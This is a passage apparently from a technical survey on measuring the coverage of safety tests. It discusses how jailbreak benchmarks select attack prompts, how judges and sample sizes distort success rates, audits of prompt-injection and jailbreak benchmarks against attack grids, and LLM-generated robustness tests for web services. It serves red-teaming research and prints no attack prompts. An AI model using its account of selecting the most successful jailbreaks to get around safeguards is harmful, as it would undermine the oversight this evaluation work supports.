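Here α is the minimum coverage that the builder will accept. Zhang and colleagues compared random selection with three rules:

- RankBySuccess counts how many of the four development models each prompt breaks and takes the 500 highest counts, settling ties at random. It sets no minimum coverage.
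- BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn, taking one prompt for each, and starts again until it has 500. For each goal it takes the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that goal.
- CombinedSelection takes the most successful prompt for each of the 200 goals, then fills the other 300 places by success alone.

An invented pool of six prompts, aimed at three goals, shows how the rules differ. A 1 means that the prompt breaks the model.

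| Prompt | Goal | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A3 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C1 | C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a limit of four prompts, RankBySuccess selects B1, A1, A2 and B2. They succeed in 13 of 16 attempts (81%), but goal C has no prompt. CombinedSelection selects A1, B1 and C1, then A2, for 12 successes (75%). BestPerGoal also starts with A1, B1 and C1. It then returns to goal A, where only model 4 has not yet been jailbroken, and selects A3, for 10 successes (63%). Versatility on these four models reverses the order, with 58% for RankBySuccess, 75% for CombinedSelection and 83% for BestPerGoal.

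Ranking works better here than it did for exposing planted faults, where it picked near-duplicates. A prompt adds the same amount to effectiveness whatever else is in the set, so the 500 highest-ranked prompts are the most effective set of 500 for the development models. When α is 100%, CombinedSelection also finds the most effective set that covers every goal. Any such set contains a prompt for each goal, and replacing that prompt with the goal's best prompt cannot lower the total.

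BestPerGoal applies greedy selection to pairs of goal and model, and it can run out of things to cover, as FaultLens did. If the first prompt selected for a goal jailbreaks all four development models, every other prompt for that goal scores zero, so the published procedure can't distinguish a strong prompt from a useless one.

### The price of full coverage

These are the single-turn results on the ten evaluation models, in percent:

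| Rule | Effectiveness | Coverage | Versatility | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 95 | 66.7 | 86.7 |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3 | 100 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3 | 100 | 81.0 | 75.6 |

RankBySuccess covered 155 goals with 500 prompts, while random selection covered 190. If every goal were equally common in the pool, about 300 randomly selected prompts would cover 155 goals.

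It also gained nothing in triggered coverage. Against an average evaluation model, 409 of the RankBySuccess prompts succeeded, compared with 266 of the random ones, but the two sets of successes covered almost the same number of goals (134 and 133). Nearly all of the 143 extra successes were on goals where the model had already failed.

CombinedSelection restored the 45 missing goals but lowered effectiveness by 1.5 points, or between seven and eight successes per model. With it, an average model failed on 28 more goals. BestPerGoal raised that increase by another nine goals but produced 35 fewer successes than CombinedSelection.

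Effectiveness fell only slightly, mainly because full coverage required few changes. Restoring 45 goals takes 45 prompts, or 9% of the benchmark, so effectiveness could have fallen by about nine points at most. The replacements were also fairly effective, succeeding about 65% of the time if the prompts they displaced succeeded at the average rate.

Covering every goal would probably reduce the attack success rate more in a smaller benchmark. With only 200 places, CombinedSelection would have to give each goal exactly one prompt, leaving no places for the strongest prompts overall. With fewer than 200, it could not cover every goal.

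In the multi-turn benchmark, the cost disappeared:

| Rule | Effectiveness | Coverage | Versatility | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.0 | 90.5 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| RankBySuccess | 77.5 | 89.5 | 76.1 | 71.1 |
| BestPerGoal | 64.0 | 100 | 85.5 | 62.2 |
| CombinedSelection | 78.1 | 100 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

RankBySuccess dropped only 21 goals here, and CombinedSelection restored them while scoring 0.6 points higher on effectiveness. CombinedSelection could not have beaten RankBySuccess on the four development models, where ranking is optimal, but success on those models only roughly predicts success on the ten others. A gap of 0.6 points is three prompts per model, so the safest reading is that restoring the goals did not measurably reduce effectiveness. BestPerGoal scored 2.5 points higher than CombinedSelection on versatility but 14 points lower on effectiveness.

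### Aiming at every goal and triggering few

Zhang and colleagues also ran HarmBench's plain requests on the ten models. Coverage was 100%, since the benchmark contains every goal, but versatility was only 18.4%, meaning that the average model complied with about 37 of the 200 requests. Effectiveness was also 18.4%, because with one prompt per goal, the share of successful prompts equals the share of triggered goals.

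BestPerGoal used the same 200 goals and reached 85.4%, so the goals themselves were not the problem. HarmBench's low versatility means that models usually refuse these requests when asked plainly, which reflects well on the models. But a reader who saw only the 100% could conclude that the benchmark had tested every weakness, when it had tested only the easiest case for most goals.

Like any triggered coverage, versatility falls when the models improve. Builders who want to know whether they have left something out should therefore check coverage first, then use versatility to see whether the prompts are strong enough to reveal failures.

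The average over models hides a large gap between the hardened Llama 3 and the other nine models. In an analysis that appears to use the RankBySuccess benchmark, only 7.0% of the prompts succeeded against the hardened Llama 3, so the other nine averaged about 90%. On average, those nine must have failed on at least 145 of the 155 covered goals. Triggered coverage for these nine models was low almost entirely because the benchmark had no prompts for the other 45 goals.

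### Goals as a list of failure types

HarmBench also groups its 200 goals into seven broad categories, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and the RankBySuccess benchmark has prompts from all seven. Its coverage is therefore 100% by category but 77.5% by goal. If Zhang and colleagues had counted only categories, they would have missed the loss of coverage from ranking by success.

Grouping failures by goal, like grouping them by label pair, doesn't separate them by cause. If one trick works for 150 goals, it adds 150 types of failure to the versatility count, although a developer might fix them all with one change. But the benchmark draws fairly evenly on all four attack programs, so a single trick is less likely to account for all the failures.

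Mazeika and colleagues wanted HarmBench to include a broad set of requests, partly because developers differ in which behaviours they want to prevent. A later section compares HarmBench with wider lists of harms.

Unlike some automatic benchmark builders, *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) sets no minimum coverage. It has a language model propose topics for harmful requests and search for the topics that models refuse least often. The only constraint is that the requests must be harmful. The resulting safety dataset had a success rate of 38%, compared with 28% for HarmBench, but the objective doesn't prevent the search from settling on a few neighbouring topics. The paper suggests diversity and coverage as possible goals for future work.

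### Telling models apart

A benchmark can find many failures and still be poor at telling models apart. In the single-turn results, RankBySuccess separated 32 of the 45 pairs of models, while random selection separated 39. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which success rates bunch together because most prompts succeed against most models. For example, the success rate was 93.8% against Llama 3.1 70B and 90.2% against Gemma 2 27B. With 500 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals extend about two or three points either side, so these two overlap.

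The multi-turn results don't fit this explanation, because CombinedSelection had both the highest effectiveness and the highest separability. BestPerGoal separated the fewest pairs of models, fewer than random selection. Each pair accounts for 2.2 points of separability, so some of these differences come from only one or two pairs. The trade-off between effectiveness and separability seems plausible for very strong prompts, but it isn't a general rule.

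*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which concerns models that read both pictures and text, applies separability to single test items. If a share p of the models gives a harmful response to an item, the item's score is

separability of an item = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 if half the models fail and 0 if all or none do. The prompts at the top of the RankBySuccess list jailbreak all four development models, so they score 0 and cannot distinguish between those models. Someone who wants to rank models should therefore choose different prompts from the same pool than someone who wants to find failures.

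The confidence intervals may be too narrow. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) resamples whole families of related prompts when it estimates confidence intervals, because prompts built from the same request share its content and so are not independent. The RankBySuccess benchmark has about three prompts for each goal it covers. If Zhang and colleagues resampled prompts one by one, as is usual, they will have counted some pairs of models as separated when the evidence was too weak.

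Separated scores can also rank models in the wrong order. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) checks for this by comparing safe models with copies that have had their safeguards removed, so the right order is known in advance. With models of three sizes, the scores distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. This check shows only that a test can detect a very large difference in safety, which non-overlapping intervals alone don't show.

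### Dependence on the development models

Selection uses results from four development models to predict how other models will behave. This worked well in 2025. In a wider test of RankBySuccess on 13 models, the attack success rate was above 60% on every model, and on ten of them it exceeded the average for the development models. Effectiveness also rose as the researchers added development models and attack programs.

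Prompts chosen with the help of Llama models might be unfairly hard on other Llama models. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the two Llama development models, and the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rate against Gemma 2 27B from 90.2% to 88.6%. They also built a new benchmark that shared no prompts with the original, and it reversed the order of only 4 of the 45 pairs of evaluation models.

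These checks measure success rates and rankings, not coverage. A rebuilt benchmark could rank the models in the same order while dropping a different set of goals, and the researchers did not report whether this happened. With four development models, a prompt's count can only range from 0 to 4. Many prompts must therefore be tied at the cut-off, so chance probably decides whether some goals stay in the benchmark.

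Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, more carefully separate the models used to build the test from the models being tested. Their rules forbid testing any model that helped write the attacks or tune their settings. They found one breach after the tests had run, involving Qwen 2.5 7B, and disclosed it. They estimate that it would not have changed the model's grade.

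The results from Maple and colleagues also suggest that the 2025 success rates are out of date. Across eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, published attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, far below the roughly 80% in Jailbreak Distillation. Safer models probably explain only part of the gap, because the two benchmarks use different requests, attacks and judges, and Maple and colleagues did not select individual attack prompts for success. But if most prompts now fail, a rule that ranks them by success has fewer successful prompts to choose from, and requiring full coverage could change the success rate by a quite different amount.

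### Fixing coverage in advance

Maple and colleagues cite Jailbreak Distillation for the way it renews its prompts, but they use a quota to ensure coverage. Their benchmark has 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of hazard, or 264 in all, so it covers all 11 equally before any attack runs.

They started with about 12,000 plain requests and tried them on 12 models. They kept the requests that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, ranked them by how many models answered safely, and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers picked the final 24, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to turn into attacks.

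This ranking favours requests that most models refuse, unlike RankBySuccess, which favours prompts that most models obey. Maple and colleagues rank this way because they measure how much worse a model gets under attack, and an attack can't break a safeguard that is already failing. Requiring two unsafe answers removes requests that are harmless or that no model would ever fulfil. It may also remove rare failures, since a request that only one of the 12 models answers unsafely never reaches the reviewers.

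Maple and colleagues argue that coverage cannot be compared across jailbreak benchmarks, because each uses its own scheme of attacks and harms.

### How the judge affects coverage

Effectiveness and versatility both depend on a language model that classifies answers as harmful or not. Zhang and colleagues checked their multi-turn judge on 100 conversations labelled by three experts. Its labels matched the majority on 98 of them, including all 91 on which the experts were unanimous. For single-turn answers, they relied on an earlier study that found high agreement with people.

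Ninety-eight per cent is unusually good. Maple and colleagues found that their own judges passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones in a set labelled by people. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because judges with those error rates would have reported at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, and the reported rate under attack was 18.7%. Even so, the check shows how badly a judge can do on difficult answers.

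False alarms distort versatility more than effectiveness, because a single one is enough to mark a goal as triggered. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a goal whose three prompts all fail still has a 14% chance of counting as triggered. At a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the chance is 76%. Missed successes matter less, since another successful prompt for the same goal can make up for them. A judge that errs in both directions could therefore get effectiveness about right and still overstate versatility.

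*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows the effect on real data by rescoring 12 million answers from one small model to 400 harmful prompts. Under the original judge, every prompt produced at least one harmful answer. Under HarmBench's classifier, 2 prompts produced none, and when both judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, 23 prompts produced none. If each prompt counts as a failure type, requiring agreement lowered triggered coverage from 100% to 94%, even though the model and its answers stayed the same.

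Other work from 2026 finds much larger effects on the hit rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. A judge that looks for keywords put the attacks' success rate at 96.0%, while a language model with stricter instructions put it at 2.7%. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the instructions to the same judge moved one model's rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%.

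Testers can't solve this by adopting a well-known judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ranks HarmBench's judge among the strong performers. But on the labelled answers in *JailMeter* (2026), only 52.7% of the successes that HarmBench's method reported were real. A judge's accuracy depends on the answers it judges, so builders need to check the judge on answers from their own benchmark.

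Triggered coverage also depends on how many answers the tester collects. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request without a jailbreak and sampled 100 answers to each. The success rate reached 50% under the stricter judge, because models that refuse at first sometimes comply on a later attempt. HarmBench's 18.4% versatility would probably have been higher if Zhang and colleagues had asked each question 100 times, but its coverage would still have been 100%.

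## Public safety benchmarks checked against lists of attacks and harms

People who build a benchmark usually also write its list of categories, so the benchmark covers the whole list. HarmBench, for example, includes all 510 of its own harmful requests. Finding what a benchmark leaves out requires comparing it with a list its builders did not write.

In May 2026, researchers published an audit of six public benchmarks of attacks on language models. They arranged attacks from the research literature in a grid of 24 cells and found that the benchmarks tested only six of the cells. Other researchers have compared benchmarks with lists of harms, which sort tests by what the model might help someone do rather than by how an attacker gets it to comply.

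### From 932 studies to 24 cells

The team had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 932 security studies from 2023 to 2026 and extract every named attack on a model already in use. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks. The studies used up to 29 names for a single attack, so without merging, that attack would have been counted 29 times.

The attacks were sorted into a tree of increasingly specific categories with 507 endpoints, or leaves. Of these, 401 contain at least one attack from the 932 studies. The other 106 come from threat modelling, in which security specialists reason from a system's design about how someone could attack it.

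Each leaf then goes into a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are safety bypass (the model produces harmful text), system hijacking (it takes an unauthorised action), information exfiltration (it gives away private data) and service disruption (it becomes slow, expensive or unreliable). These targets follow STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats in software security. The team defines each technique by the defence that would stop it, so two attacks share a cell if they have the same target and the same defence would stop both. This is closer to grouping failures by the repair they need than grouping them by label pair or harmful request.

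The sorting is fairly reliable at the cell level. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks agreed on the leaf for 70% of them and on the cell for 86%. An expert who read 13 of the papers by hand found that the language model had failed to extract 9 of their 85 attacks, all lesser-known ones.

The team mapped the benchmarks from their documentation. They listed each benchmark's attack methods, matched each method to a leaf, and looked up the leaf's cell. A benchmark fully covers a cell if it has at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests there, and partly covers it if it has one to four methods. Attacks in benchmarks for AI agents often match no single leaf, so the team placed those by technique and goal.

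### Six cells with a test

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo are the three main benchmarks in the audit. The last two test agents that use tools.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | none | none |
| System hijacking | none | none | none | none | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | none |
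| Information exfiltration | none | none | none | none | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | none |
| Service disruption | none | none | none | none | none | none |

Together, the six benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. The other three benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no cells because they test only safety bypass with techniques that HarmBench already includes. None of the six tests service disruption as a target or model internals as a technique.

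Of the three main benchmarks, HarmBench shares no cells with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, so the total is six, not eight. The team's report that the three have no cells in common is therefore wrong about InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

All six benchmarks judge the content of an answer, but a service disruption attack can succeed even when the answer is harmless or correct. More prompts of the usual kind would therefore not fill the service disruption row. A test for these attacks would have to record time and cost, which none of the six does.

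### Redrawing the grid

The 25% depends on how the team divided up attacks. These are some other ways of counting the same benchmarks:

| Way of counting | Cells | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grid | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Published grid, ignoring partly covered cells | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Service disruption split into three rows | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Safety bypass split into two rows, both tested | 30 | 10 | 33% |
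| Targets only | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Techniques only | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The third line is a realistic alternative because the team describes three kinds of service disruption. The fourth is a hypothetical case in which someone divides harmful text into two kinds and HarmBench tests both with all four of its techniques. This split raises the percentage, although the team states that splitting rows or columns can only lower it. Splitting a row raises coverage whenever the row is better covered than average and the benchmarks test all of its parts.

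The team is right, though, that the service disruption row stays empty however finely anyone divides it. Only merging it with another row would hide the gap, so the empty row is a more reliable finding than the 25%.

Weighting changes the result even more. If every leaf counts equally instead of every cell, coverage rises to about 80%, because 74% of the leaves concern safety bypass, where HarmBench has most of its tests. The team rejects this figure because the number of leaves in an area reflects how much researchers have studied it, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. That objection seems fair, but counting cells equally is no better a measure of danger. A company whose agent handles payments has more to fear from system hijacking than from harmful text, while the reverse may be true for a company with a children's chatbot. Each would need its own weights, based on how likely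 each kind of attack is and how much damage it would do.

### Whether the empty cells are real threats

Most of the untested cells contain published attacks. The studies include at least one attack in 19 of the 24 cells, and the benchmarks cover five of those, leaving 14 untested. The team counted 37 distinct attacks from 25 papers in one of those 14 cells, service disruption by instructional techniques.

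The remaining five cells have no leaves but still count in the denominator. The team considers three of them plausible threats that the studies did not cover or that the sorting placed in other cells. In the other two, an attacker would have to defeat two defences at once.

One of the five cells is information exfiltration by indirect injection, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test even though the list contains no attack type for it. An empty cell can therefore reflect a gap in the list as easily as an absence of danger. Leaving out all five cells would barely change the result, which would be 5/19, or 26%.

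A published attack may also be irrelevant to a particular system. Six of the leaves are attacks that require access to a model's internals or to the hardware it runs on. These attacks matter for models that anyone can download, but much less for a model that people can reach only through a website.

Private test suites may cover further cells, so 18 cells is an upper bound on the gap and 25% is a lower bound on coverage. The team calls its result a lower bound on the gap, but the reason it gives, that private suites may cover more, supports the opposite. The gap in attacks tested could still be worse than these figures suggest, because a cell counts as covered even if a benchmark tests only a few of the attacks in it.

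### Different benchmarks, different gaps

An audit's result also depends on which benchmarks it includes. In the same month, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 agent benchmarks with ten broad risk categories, such as direct misuse, privacy and loss of human control, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They found broad coverage, as one would expect with more benchmarks and fewer, wider categories. They warn that counting covered categories often overstates how deeply the benchmarks test them.

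Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks from three of the categories to check whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. A model's rank in one category therefore did not predict its rank in another, so one category's tests could not replace another's. However, the benchmarks also differ in method, which could also have made the rankings differ.

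*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. A language model sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into these 22 categories. On average, 93% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination or unreliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

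Those zeros are less alarming given which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. They used six, made up of benchmarks that developers commonly report and one newer set of expert questions. None was designed to test for loss of control, and 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The result is good evidence that a developer cannot satisfy the Code with standard benchmarks alone, but it doesn't rule out that the missing tests exist elsewhere.

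### Three lists of harms

The three benchmarks below took their categories from different places and chose very different numbers of tests for each.

| Benchmark | Source of the list | Categories | Tests per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Ten earlier datasets, merged and refined | 44 | 10 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Government rules and company policies | 314 | about 18 |
| AILuminate | Consensus of a working group | 12 | 1,000 in each of two sets |

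In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier safety datasets as unbalanced. They sorted the prompts from ten of them into a common set of categories and found nearly three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. A model's average score on such data therefore depends heavily on how it handles fraud.

To settle their list of categories, the researchers merged those of the ten datasets and split vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories, and four of the researchers read every prompt that didn't fit and decided whether to add or divide a category. They repeated this until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. This process can reveal a category that the first draft missed, but only if one of the ten datasets has a prompt for it.

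*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of harms that other work had extracted from government and company documents rather than the research literature. The sources were 8 sets of government rules in the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies of 9 AI companies. The list has four tiers, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, and the benchmark's 5,694 prompts cover the bottom tier.

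Zeng and colleagues measured three other benchmarks against the 45 categories in the third tier. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier datasets, covered 32 (71%), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51%) and HarmBench covered 12 (27%). None of them covered automated decision-making, such as letting a chatbot decide who gets a loan, although the rules of all three jurisdictions address it.

HarmBench thus covers 100% of its own list of requests, 27% of this list of harms and 17% of the grid of attacks (four of the 24 cells). All three figures describe targeted coverage, so they would be the same even if every model refused every prompt.

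A list drawn from laws and policies helps a company that has to show compliance, but it can only include what officials and companies thought to write down. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, credits AIR-Bench 2024 with making clear whose values define harm. It also points out that the benchmark does not specify which risks might arise outside those documents and tests only single questions and answers.

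AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate* how a working group open to anyone agreed on 12 hazards, including violent crimes, privacy and hate. The benchmark has a practice set of 12,000 prompts and a second set that determines a model's grade. The second set is confidential so that developers can't train on it.

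Two of the 12 hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", and a tester can leave them out if they don't matter for the product. Leaving out both shortens the reference list to ten. This could improve a model's overall result even if the model hasn't changed, so testers should report which hazards the result includes.

Giving every hazard 1,000 prompts also gives every hazard the same weight in the overall count of unsafe answers, so medical advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. AILuminate grades each hazard separately, which lets readers apply their own weights to the hazards, but not to the kinds of harm within a hazard. "Nonviolent crimes", for example, includes fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking, and the category's quota doesn't fix how many prompts each gets.

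Finer categories can reveal weaknesses that averages over broad categories hide. In AIR-Bench 2024, models refused requests for hate speech more consistently than requests in any other third-tier category. Within the hate speech category, nearly all models refused to attack people for their age, but many complied with requests to attack people for their occupation or genetic information.

### Where the lists stand in 2026

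In mid-2026 MLCommons still offered AILuminate's safety test as version 1.0 with the same 12 hazards, and published results for English and French. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models were tested across the AILuminate family, which includes the jailbreak benchmark described earlier.

MLCommons has started to list attacks as well as harms. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a method for jailbreak testing that first classifies attacks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category. MLCommons argues that this classification has to come before the prompts because it determines coverage and balance. A benchmark built this way could show which techniques it covers for each hazard, much as the May audit does for targets.

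Models now score similarly on some older tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a suite that includes HarmBench. It suggests that such benchmarks may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate the leading models. One response is to add categories, but when failures are rare, each category needs more tests to find any.

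### Ten tests or a thousand

With a fixed number of prompts, every extra category leaves fewer for the others. If n tests in a category give a failure rate of p, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives these results:

| Tests in the category | Interval if half fail | Interval if none fail |
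|---|---|---|
| 10 (SORRY-Bench) | 24% to 76% | 0% to 28% |
| 18 (AIR-Bench 2024) | 29% to 71% | 0% to 18% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0% to 4% |
| 1,000 (AILuminate) | 47% to 53% | 0% to 0.4% |

A model that passes all ten tests could still have a true failure rate above 25%. Suppose one model fails 2 of 10 self-harm prompts and another fails 5. The 95% confidence intervals for their failure rates overlap widely, so the results don't show which is safer. If the models instead fail 20 and 50 of 100 prompts, the intervals are 13% to 29% and 40% to 60%, which is a clear difference.

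Even 1,000 tests can be too few to check whether a model meets a strict standard. To earn AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", a model must give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. A model with no unsafe answers among the 1,000 prompts for one hazard could still have a true rate of 0.4%.

The table also makes AIR-Bench 2024 look more thorough than it is. Its builders wrote five to ten basic prompts per category and reworded them in two ways, so the 18 prompts probably come from about six different requests. Like jailbreaks written for the same goal, these prompts are not independent tests. The same applies to SORRY-Bench's 20 rewordings of each prompt, which add 8,800 prompts and show how much wording matters but still leave each category with ten different requests.

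Small categories also distort triggered coverage. If a model fails 5% of the time in every category, ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one failure. With ten tests per category, SORRY-Bench would on average show failures in about 18 of its 44 categories, and luck would determine which ones. With 100 tests per category, the chance is over 99%, and nearly all 44 would show a failure.

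Measuring all 314 of AIR-Bench 2024's categories with reasonable precision, at 100 prompts each, would take 31,400 prompts, more than five times as many as the benchmark has. Grouping the categories by tier partly solves this problem. The benchmark's 5,694 prompts average about 127 for each of the 45 third-tier categories, enough for an interval of roughly nine percentage points either side of the measured rate if the prompts were independent. A tester can report rates at that level and use the bottom-tier results to decide what to investigate further.

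Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, describes the same choice for human testers. Fifty testers spending an hour each can try many kinds of attack, while five experts spending ten hours each can explore a few in much more depth. Neither plan is better for every purpose, so the chapter recommends setting a minimum number of tests per category and building a large bank of tests that can be used for either broad or deep evaluations.

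A tester could use such a bank in two rounds, first running a few tests in every category and then many more where something failed. The second round should use new prompts, and the tester should calculate failure rates from that round alone. With 314 categories, some will do badly in the first round by chance, and including those results would overstate their failure rates. Categories with no failures also need some second-round tests, since ten passes are weak evidence of safety.

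## Microservices: counting failure modes after the tests have run

Builders of safety benchmarks usually list harms or attacks before they run any tests. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (May 2026), Tigulla and Vieira instead ran 663 tests on two web applications, then compiled a list of failure modes from the errors that came up. On one application, a single language model's tests covered the entire list, but the list could not include any failure that every test had missed.

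### What counts as a failure mode

Microservices are small programs that run separately and send each other requests over a network. The two applications are demonstration web shops, TeaStore with 6 services and the OpenTelemetry Astronomy Shop with 27. Each shop accepts requests at addresses called endpoints, such as one for adding a product to the cart. A robustness test sends an endpoint a damaged request to see whether the shop can handle it.

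Tigulla and Vieira define a failure mode as a combination of endpoint, parameter and input change that makes the server report an internal error. In TeaStore, a request to add a product fails both when the product number is missing and when it is empty, and these count as two modes. After checking the combinations against the source code, the researchers counted 9 modes in TeaStore and 14 in the Astronomy Shop.

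Three language models wrote the tests: Qwen3 14B, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each worked under seven prompts:

- ZeroShot gives only a description of the endpoints.
- Structured gives a table of which damaged value to send to which endpoint.
- FewShot gives three or four working tests as examples.
- Chain-of-Thought asks the model to reason through the kinds of damage first.
- Self-Refine has the model draft, criticise and rewrite its tests.
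- Guided gives general rules for damaging each type of data, taken from earlier robustness research.
- GuidedFewShot adds examples to those rules.

The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt and shop once. Of the 42 runs, 4 crashed or produced unusable output, leaving 38 valid runs.

### Union coverage and similarity

For two runs A and B and a reference list L,

union coverage = |A ∪ B| ÷ |L|

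Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The bars stand for the number of modes in a set. A ∪ B contains every mode that at least one run triggers, and A ∩ B contains the modes that both trigger. The similarity is 1 if the runs trigger the same modes and 0 if they have none in common.

In the Astronomy Shop, Qwen2.5 Coder triggered seven modes under Structured and eight under GuidedFewShot. Three modes appear in both runs, so together the runs cover 7 + 8 − 3 = 12 distinct modes. Union coverage is 12/14, or 86%, and the similarity is 3/12, or 0.25.

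The table shows the number of modes that the best single run triggered, the number that all the models triggered together, and the average similarity between pairs of models.

| Prompt | TeaStore: best run | All models | Similarity | Astronomy Shop: best run | All models | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShot | 1 | 1 | not reported | 4 | 5 | not reported |
| Structured | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
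| FewShot | 5 | 8 | 0.16 | 4 | 6 | 0.31 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 4 | 7 | 0.30 | 6 | 7 | 0.49 |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 5 | 0.13 | 6 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Guided | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 6 | 7 | 0.43 |
| GuidedFewShot | 5 | 6 | 0.38 | 8 | 9 | 0.12 |

The best single runs covered 5 of 9 modes (56%) and 8 of 14 (57%).

With the Structured prompt, every model triggered the same two failure modes in TeaStore. In the Astronomy Shop, Llama's run crashed, and the two remaining models triggered the same seven. The prompt already included a table of what to send where, so the models only had to translate it into code. Tigulla and Vieira conclude that someone who has such a table might as well write the tests by hand.

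Low similarity doesn't guarantee that the models complement one another. GuidedFewShot's similarity in the Astronomy Shop is 0.12, and the researchers write that running all three models brings substantial gains. But Qwen2.5 Coder alone triggered eight modes and all three models together triggered nine, so the other two added one. Similarity is also low when one set is much smaller than the other. A run that triggers one of another run's eight modes, and no others, has a similarity of 1/8 with it and adds no new modes.

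The 0.00 for Self-Refine is even less informative. Under that prompt, Qwen2.5 Coder left out the line that checks for server errors, so its tests triggered no failure modes, and an empty set has no overlap with any other. Union coverage is a better way to judge which runs are worth combining.

### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Tigulla and Vieira conclude that changing the prompt produces more variety than changing the model. Runs of one model under different prompts had an average similarity of 0.16 in TeaStore and 0.19 in the Astronomy Shop, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 for different models under the same prompt. In the Astronomy Shop, Qwen2.5 Coder covered all 14 failure modes with three prompts (Structured, GuidedFewShot and ZeroShot), while the best group of models under one prompt covered 64%.

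These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Structured prompt's perfect scores raise the average similarity between models. Over the other five prompts with reported similarities, the mean is 0.23 in TeaStore and 0.27 in the Astronomy Shop. The researchers also picked the three winning prompts after seeing the results, from 35 possible trios. There are only seven groups of models under one prompt, so the best trio of prompts had more chances to do well. In TeaStore, three models under FewShot covered eight of the nine modes in three runs, and no single model covered more with all its prompts combined.

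Different prompts seem to find different kinds of failure. Only ZeroShot runs tried to check out with an empty or invalid cart. Prompts that concentrate on damaging parameters probably make models less likely to test steps performed in the wrong order. Given the Guided prompt's rule to replace a value with "null", all three models sent an empty value and never left the parameter out. GuidedFewShot, whose examples showed both an empty value and a missing parameter, led to two more failure modes in TeaStore.

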